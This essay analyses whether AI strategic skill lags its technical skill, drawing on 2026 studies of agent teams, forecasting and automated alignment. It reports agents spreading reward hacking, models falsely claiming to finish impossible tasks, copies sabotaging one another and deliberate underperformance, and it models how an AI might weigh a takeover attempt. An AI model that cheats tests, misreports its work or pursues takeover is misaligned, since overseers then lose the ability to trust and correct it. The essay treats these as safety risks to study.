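The Navier–Stokes proof shows what a large team of agents can achieve in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found it had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the group was that large throughout, it worked for 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work in 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

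But it is unclear whether an hour of an agent's work is worth more or less than an hour of a person's. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens per working day, which would make the run equivalent to about 2,200 working years of human thought. Epoch AI also notes that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the run would be equivalent to between 65 and 650 working years.

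The agents did much of their own coordinating, sending 2.7 million messages, but OpenAI's staff made some of the most strategic decisions, including where to concentrate the effort. The staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations never break down and others to prove that they can. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

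After the agents found their proof, another OpenAI model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verify it. Because of this check, nobody needed good judgment to tell the successful attempt from the failures. If 10,000 agents spent 88 hours working out how to win over a government, they would produce many plans, but no program could identify the one that would work.

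### Recognising the best attempt

If each attempt has a chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 works is 99.3%. But a planner who can carry out only one of 500 such plans, and can't tell which would work, still has a 1% chance of success.

Imperfect judgment is of limited help when good plans are rare. Suppose five of the 500 plans are good, and a reviewer approves 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. The reviewer will approve four or five good plans and about 50 bad ones, so an approved plan has only an 8% chance of being good. If a second reviewer with independent errors also approves it, the chance rises to 45%, and a third such approval raises it to 88%. Copies of an AI could serve as any number of reviewers, but if they all make the same mistakes,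 the chance stays at 8%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show how much the success of a group of agents depends on whether they can check their work. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, reviewed one another's findings and sent them to a separate agent for a final decision. They found 266 flaws. In the other, teams of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, with baffling controls, and were very hard to learn. Assigning roles or appointing one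 agent as chief executive made little difference. Anthropic says the models have poor taste in games. An agent can test whether a security flaw is real, but it can't easily test whether people will enjoy a game. Political plans are similarly hard to test.

### Shared mistakes

Averaging many judgments cancels the errors that differ between them and leaves the errors they share. If each judgment has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n judgments is

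σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the copies' errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 judgments cuts the standard deviation of the error by 90%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of copies cuts it by at most about 29%, because half the variance always remains. The average is then never more accurate than the average of two independent judgments (1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation).

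*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation in nine models from seven families as they judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models like them could never raise this above about 2.6. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes, though this comparison favours them because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

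Those models came from different companies, and copies of one model should have even more errors in common. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of small models. On a hard multiple-choice test, 30 copies that debated gave answers no more varied than a single copy's. On mathematics problems with open answers, 30 copies that revised their work without seeing one another's gave answers about as varied as those of six independent agents, but with debate the variety fell to the equivalent of fewer than two.

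Adding members can make a team worse, as happened when weak bots joined Metaculus's forecasting teams. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model's accuracy on algebra questions rose from 61% with two copies to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight.

Mixing different models reduces the problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that it was the only change they tested that lifted the limit on a team's variety. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the best way to combine 15 models' answers gave more weight to models with independent errors than to models that were accurate on their own. To mix models, an AI seeking power would have to rely on other developers' models, which might not share its goals.

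Copies also tend to act alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When agents had to share a system that could handle only a few jobs at once, they all flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million jobs. A crowd of human users might also have overloaded it, but would probably have tried a wider range of tactics. An opponent who finds a weakness in one copy's approach has likely found it in all of them.

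Copies can also learn bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the cheats first and rejected nearly all of them, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

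Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So when agents build on one another's work, one agent's bad choice can spread to many others, which makes their errors more correlated than if they had worked separately.

However, agents didn't always keep cheating on later problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely than others to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. The results also depended heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times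 it saw an accepted cheat. Part of the effect may also be that agents learned from the record how to pass a test they had failed to pass honestly, and useful methods should spread in the same way.

### Waiting for other people

Speed helps only with the part of a plan that the AI carries out itself. If a share w of the plan's time is spent waiting for people or physical processes, and the AI does the rest s times faster, the whole plan becomes

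1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster. If a fifth of the time is waiting, unlimited speed makes the plan at most five times faster. If half of it is waiting, the limit is two. Long-range politics has a lot of waiting in it, because elections come on fixed dates, officials consult colleagues before they commit themselves, and trust takes repeated dealings to build.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* makes the same point about ordinary work. A customer support agent can talk only as fast as the customer, and an assembly-line worker can't work faster than the line. It adds that a million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

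The formula assumes that the plan stays the same, but a fast AI could choose a plan with less waiting, or pursue many plans at once. It could also use the waiting time to think. If a foreign ministry takes a week to answer a letter, an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person has the equivalent of almost a year to prepare for the reply. Speed also seems to have substituted directly for skill in persuasion, since AI lost its lead over elite debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

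The extra year would be very useful if the AI only needed time to work through the ministry's possible replies and draft an answer to each. It would be much less useful if the AI misunderstood what the ministry wanted, because only the reply would contain the information needed to correct the mistake.

### How well copies work together

These limits matter less if copies can form better organisations than people can. Second Thoughts points out that a team of AIs would never have to wait for its one expert, because it could copy the expert along with its memories. The AIs might also share memories directly, and well-aligned AIs would not play office politics or cover up problems.

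Epoch AI adds that millions of AI workers who learned on the job and pooled what they learned could acquire missing skills very quickly. This seriously challenges the idea that AI will lack practice at strategy. Copies working for 1,000 companies could take part in more contract negotiations in a year than any person does in a career. But they would still have to wait to learn which contracts turned out well, and pooling experience would not increase the number of governments they could practise on.

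Copies could also rehearse a plan, with one playing the planner and others playing opponents. This should catch careless mistakes, such as a proposal that an opponent would obviously reject. It is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of people, because a copy playing a government minister has the same mistaken ideas about ministers as the copy that wrote the plan.

There is good evidence that agents can specialise. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, 45 agents working together built their own tools and concentrated on different kinds of flaw. Agents working separately found only 21 flaws, but they wrote about a quarter as much text and had instructions to search only the core of each program. In those core areas, cooperating and separate agents found about the same number of flaws for a given amount of text. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so cooperation seems to have broadened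 the search more than it raised each agent's productivity.

Evidence on coordination is more mixed. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model played games without communicating, knowing they faced copies of themselves. They did well in most two-player games, especially when both had to make the same choice, but much less well in larger teams. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) found that five of seven models needed only one attempt to resolve more than 90% of clashes over who should go where, though most clashes involved only two agents. On the harder tasks, requiring several stages of teamwork, in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), language agents earned only about 6% of the available reward, and larger models weren't reliably better.

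Copies of the same model don't necessarily trust one another either. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but didn't tell them about one another. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most conflicts between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, but copies of the newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs cooperating even though millions of users have given them different instructions, and this experiment suggests that they might at first treat one another as enemies.

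Coordination is improving quickly in some respects. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. Most models' groups chose correctly in 17–36% of cases, while Mythos 5's groups did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing the information made even the best group less accurate.

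Developers can also train agents to cooperate, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that they would. This training would also work best with verifiable rewards, so it would probably improve AI teams' technical work more than their political judgment.

Having many copies also makes a secret harder to keep. If each of 10,000 copies independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a plan away, the chance that none of them did would be less than one in 20,000. Copies that behaved almost identically would be more likely to keep the secret, because they would tend to all keep it or all reveal it. But a single dissenter can have a large effect. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate's cheat. When an honest teammate also posted a warning, only 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. Warnings worked much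 less well once the system had accepted the cheat, so a dissenting copy would have to speak up early.

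## What a period of technical superiority with limited strategy would mean for safety

If the lag is real and neither speed nor numbers makes up for it, how much it would help people depends on how long it lasts and on what people and AI systems do in the meantime.

### Estimating the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to choose a technical milestone and a strategic one and subtract the dates. AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity with superforecasters in July 2026. These milestones give a lag of about a year, but other pairs give very different answers.

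| Technical milestone | Forecasting milestone | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Claimed win over a human crowd on past questions, by September 2024 | −10 months |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Claimed parity with superforecasters on past questions, November 2025 | 4 months |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Parity on questions about data series, May 2026 | 10 months |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Likely parity overall, July 2026 | 12 months |
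| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | General-purpose models match top humans, expected by December 2026 | 17 months |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Simple bots beat professionals, projected for June 2027 | 23 months |
| Perfect olympiad score, July 2026 | Likely parity overall, July 2026 | 0 months |
| Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | Likely parity overall, July 2026 | −2 months |

The four-month figure comes from Alur and colleagues, whose system matched superforecasters on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, calls this the most careful of the early parity claims but doesn't accept it as conclusive. The system's live test had only 64 questions and compared it with market prices, not superforecasters. The 2024 claim is weaker, because its result disappeared when another researcher informally tried different questions. The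 12-month figure is therefore more credible than either.

The length of the lag also depends on which AI systems are compared. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems and expects the general-purpose models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. OpenAI's olympiad gold came from a general-purpose model, so 17 months may be a fairer estimate of the lag than 12.

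The last two rows show that the choice of technical milestone matters as much. Olympiad contestants are school students, and about one in twelve wins gold, whereas superforecasters are a small elite among adult forecasters. If we use a harder mathematical standard, the lag disappears or becomes negative. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, so AI matched these forecasters before it did something they thought very unlikely.

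A difference in ability can also be converted into time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on easy-to-verify software tasks than on METR's tasks. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest figure, the harder-to-verify work trails by 3.6 · log₂(20), or about 16 months. The author had expected a ratio of about 4, or a delay of 7 months, and now finds a ratio well above 100 plausible, which would mean at least 24 months. But METR's tasks are also technical, so the delay for strategy could be longer.

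A forecast can also supply both dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. They evidently took the new evidence to mean that both milestones would come sooner, with little change in the time between them.

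A reasonable estimate is that AI's forecasting skill lags its technical skill by about a year. Nobody can yet calculate the lag for strategy as a whole, because AI hasn't matched experts at running organisations or maintaining alliances over years.

### What people could gain

An AI with poor strategic skill would risk more by attempting a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI that wants power has to weigh attempting a takeover against what it can get by cooperating. If it values success at 100, cooperation at 60 and failure at 0, it should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. A lag in strategic skill would help keep that chance low, and people could raise the threshold by making cooperation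 more attractive to the AI.

An AI that overestimates its chances might try anyway, and its failure could warn people. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and people notice a failed attempt with probability d. The chance that they notice a failure before any attempt succeeds is

(1 − s) · d / (s + (1 − s) · d).

If 5% of takeover attempts succeed and people notice one failure in five, they get a warning before a takeover 79% of the time, compared with 32% if 30% of attempts succeed. Weak strategy therefore makes a warning considerably more likely by lowering the success rate, even if most failures go unnoticed. But this calculation assumes that AIs keep trying until one succeeds or people notice a failure, and a warning helps only if people act on it.

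People would also still hold most political power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* notes that physicists don't run the world, and attributes power less to intelligence than to the authority and trust that get many people to work together. In July 1945, for example, Leo Szilard and dozens of other scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb petitioned President Truman to restrict its use against Japan, but the petition had no effect. The comparison with physicists is less reassuring if AI comes to do most of a country's work, because no government has ever depended on physicists that much.

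Human strategists would have strong technical AI to help them, and it might improve their judgment too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. But during a lag, AI would presumably help less with judgment than with engineering.

The period would also give people time to prepare, though less than its length would normally allow. If AI made research ten times faster, a one-year lag would contain ten years' worth of technical change but only one year of elections, legislation and treaty talks.

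A lag also gives people more reason to work now on difficult questions about the later stages of AI development. Future AI systems could do over 100 times as much work on these questions, but if AI is slow to become a good strategist, that help may arrive after people have had to decide. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it will arrive in time should value working on such a question now at about half of what it would be worth if no help were coming, which is often too small a reduction to justify dropping the question.

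### What could go wrong

During a lag, AI could be very good at improving AI but unable to judge whether doing so is wise. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, raises this problem in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. A strategically competent AI might see that recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one, is too dangerous while nobody knows how to control the resulting systems. A less competent AI might simply do the research, as many human researchers do now.

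Leaders could also rely on bad strategic advice, especially if AI's success in mathematics made them trust it on everything else. Good Judgment illustrates the kind of mistake to expect with the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices shifted sharply to imply that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI that relies heavily on market prices, as the one the Financial Times tested did, would probably have followed the market, and a finance minister who consulted it would have mistaken the market's forecast for an independent second opinion.

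Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, gives a reason to think such advice would do limited damage. Conventional wisdom is often decent, and organisations succeed mostly through good execution or advantages such as a monopoly. In Gooen's illustration, improving a company's overall strategy by 20% might increase its profits by only 0.5%. If so, somewhat worse strategy should also cost an ordinary company little. This argument is much less reassuring for irreversible decisions, such as whether to let AI build a more powerful successor.

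### Safety research that nobody can check

That decision would depend on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Many developers hope that AI will do much of this research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the results could be "catastrophically misleading" even if the AIs doing it were not scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals).

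In one plan, AI agents and humans study the next, more capable AI and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new AI, which then helps assess its successor. Much of this work is easy to check, such as writing the code for an experiment. But nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how strong it is.

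Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment about such questions is systematically flawed, so an agent trained on human approval would tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Models already misreport their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can catch these failures fairly easily because they know the tasks were impossible, but they would have no known answer to check against when judging an argument that an honesty test will still work on a much more capable AI.

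Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose people start by giving a new AI a 50% chance of scheming, and ten studies then each double the odds that it is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety rise to 1,024 to 1 and the risk of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption and therefore provide no evidence, the risk is about 5%, some 50 times higher, even if the studies contain no errors apart from the shared assumption. AI researchers that share weights and training data would be especially likely to share assumptions.

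Scientists in other fields make similar mistakes but have time to correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. In AI safety, however, an overconfident assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone found the error.

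Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument, not experimental evidence, that the plan fails. They also describe possible remedies, including training agents on related tasks that are easier to check and breaking hard judgments into simpler ones, but they think both have unsolved problems. One way to test agents is to give them the records of finished research projects too recent to be in their training data and see whether they reach the right conclusions.

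A period of lag would be especially worrying because progress in making AI more capable is usually easy to measure, so AI could speed up work on its successor more than the research needed to make that successor safe. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that people should hand over safety research and strategic decisions only to AIs that are competent at work that is hard to check and wise even where feedback is poor. During a lag, AIs would probably not meet that standard, but competition might push companies to hand over the work anyway.

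### Making AI a better strategist on purpose

In February 2026, Dai proposed shortening the lag by making AIs better at strategy. They might then realise that recursive self-improvement was too dangerous and help people arrange a global pause, by advising them and persuading others. Dai had previously hoped to make AIs better at philosophy, so that aligned AIs could help align the next generation and guide people through the change. That may be too hard, so Dai now suggests strategy, which has similarly poor feedback but should be easier to train.

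Gooen suggests several tests of strategic skill that could also help train it. An AI could forecast events, play complex strategy games, or predict what particular experts would say about a strategic question after careful discussion. Copying experts' conclusions may not produce a superhuman strategist, but Dai's plan may not need one. Many people already think it unwise to build superintelligence now, so the AI would only have to be as perceptive as they are.

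Other people have proposed that AIs should refuse to do research that makes AI more capable. Dai objects that the AIs may not be competent enough to decide to refuse, and that refusing would go against what their developers want, so companies could probably train it away. Under Dai's plan, the AIs would work with people who wanted their help. But the same companies could train AIs to play down the risks, and a commenter under the post worries that this would succeed.

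The commenters also question whether strategic skill is what's missing. One thinks ordinary reasoning would be enough for an AI to notice that the leading experts disagree dramatically about whether alignment will be solved in time, and to conclude that slowing down is sensible. Another says that plenty of people already understand the danger but can't coordinate the world. An AI adviser that only shared their view would add little. Finding an agreement that rival governments would accept would help a great deal, but it takes much more skill than seeing the danger.

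The most serious objection, which Dai also raises, is that better strategy would make it easier for misaligned AIs to take over. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AIs are aligned, in which case better strategy raises the chance of a successful pause by 10 percentage points, and a 20% chance that they are misaligned, in which case it raises the chance of a takeover by 50 points. The expected gain is then 8 points and the expected loss 10, so the plan does more harm than good if a successful pause is as good as a takeover is bad. Dai recommends the approach only to people who are relatively confident that AIs near human level are aligned, and Bowkis and colleagues' argument makes that confidence harder to justify.

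A more cautious version would build tools that help groups of people plan and negotiate, without training AI agents to pursue long-range strategies. Such tools would be less useful to a misaligned AI, though it could still learn from them or influence the people who relied on them.

### A missing piece or gradual improvement

The danger of training strategic skill also depends on how suddenly that skill would matter. A reader of Gooen's essay feared that strategic skill might be the last thing AI needs before it can take over the world, in which case training it could make a takeover possible sooner. The reader preferred AI that was authoritative but more passive.

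Gooen expects AI's strategic ability to develop more like self-driving technology, which was useful as simple driver assistance long before cars could drive themselves. If transformative AI were five years away, Gooen guesses that developing an AI good enough to replace human intellectuals, and getting people to trust it, might take about three of those years. An AI twice as good as the best human intellectuals could help people decide whether to build a better one. Gooen is less confident about the safety of one 100 times as good, especially if it arrives quickly.

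These views are more compatible than they seem. Suppose a takeover has four technical stages, each with a 95% chance of success, and one strategic stage with a 10% chance. The whole plan then works about 8% of the time. If strategic skill gradually improves until that stage has a 50% chance, the whole plan works about 41% of the time. Strategy is the missing piece in this example, but the danger rises in proportion to strategic skill, with no sudden jump.

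Strategy also involves several skills, and AI may master them at different times. In many fields, people at first outperform AI, then people working with AI outperform either alone, and finally people add nothing. Chess has gone through all three stages. Forecasting now seems to be in the second. Arguing by text with a willing stranger may be close to the third, while running a company is probably still in the first or just leaving it. So there are probably several lags, and some may already be over.

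The order in which AI gains particular skills could matter more than the average lag between its technical and strategic skill. If AI became good at helping governments reach agreements before it could automate AI research, people would have a better chance of agreeing on limits in time. If it automated AI research first, they would have to negotiate those limits with little help from AI while the technology changed much faster. People can influence this order to some extent by choosing which uses of AI to fund and speed up.

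Safety plans should not assume that AI's present weaknesses are permanent. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions that its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too low. A few months later, AI was proving so many theorems that the author also reconsidered a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though that case turned out to be ambiguous. A five-year safety plan that has AI do the engineering and people do the strategy might be obsolete within a year.

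### Signs that the lag is closing

Conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow from each possible action, may be the most informative thing to watch next. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them around November 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute is also using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

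The thresholds below are judgment calls. An AI that wanted to hide its ability could do badly on purpose, so missing a threshold is weaker evidence than passing it.

| Sign | Threshold | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Live forecasting | A team of bots beats professionals by a statistically significant margin in two consecutive seasons. With about 100 shared questions, this takes a lead of about 3.5 points each time. | Most questions resolve within months, and rivals don't react to the forecasts. Professionals who use AI may also keep up with it. |
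| Independent judgment | A system beats the market prices it sees, after a correction for the number of systems tested. None had done so by August 2026, according to Dominus. | The prices are ten days old when forecasts are due, so a system could win by reading newer news. |
| Conditional forecasts | AI matches superforecasters at predicting the results of different choices, both in games and in the real world. | Games are much simpler than politics, and in the real world only one choice gets tested. |
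| Running a business | Over a year, AI earns more than the median of 20 experienced managers who have the same tools, customers and rivals. | Profits may come from broken promises or illegal deals that cost the business more later. |
| Hard-to-check work | The time horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks falls from about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks to less than 4 times, a delay of about 7 months at the current pace. | The ratio would also fall if technical progress slowed, and both sets of tasks are still mostly technical. |
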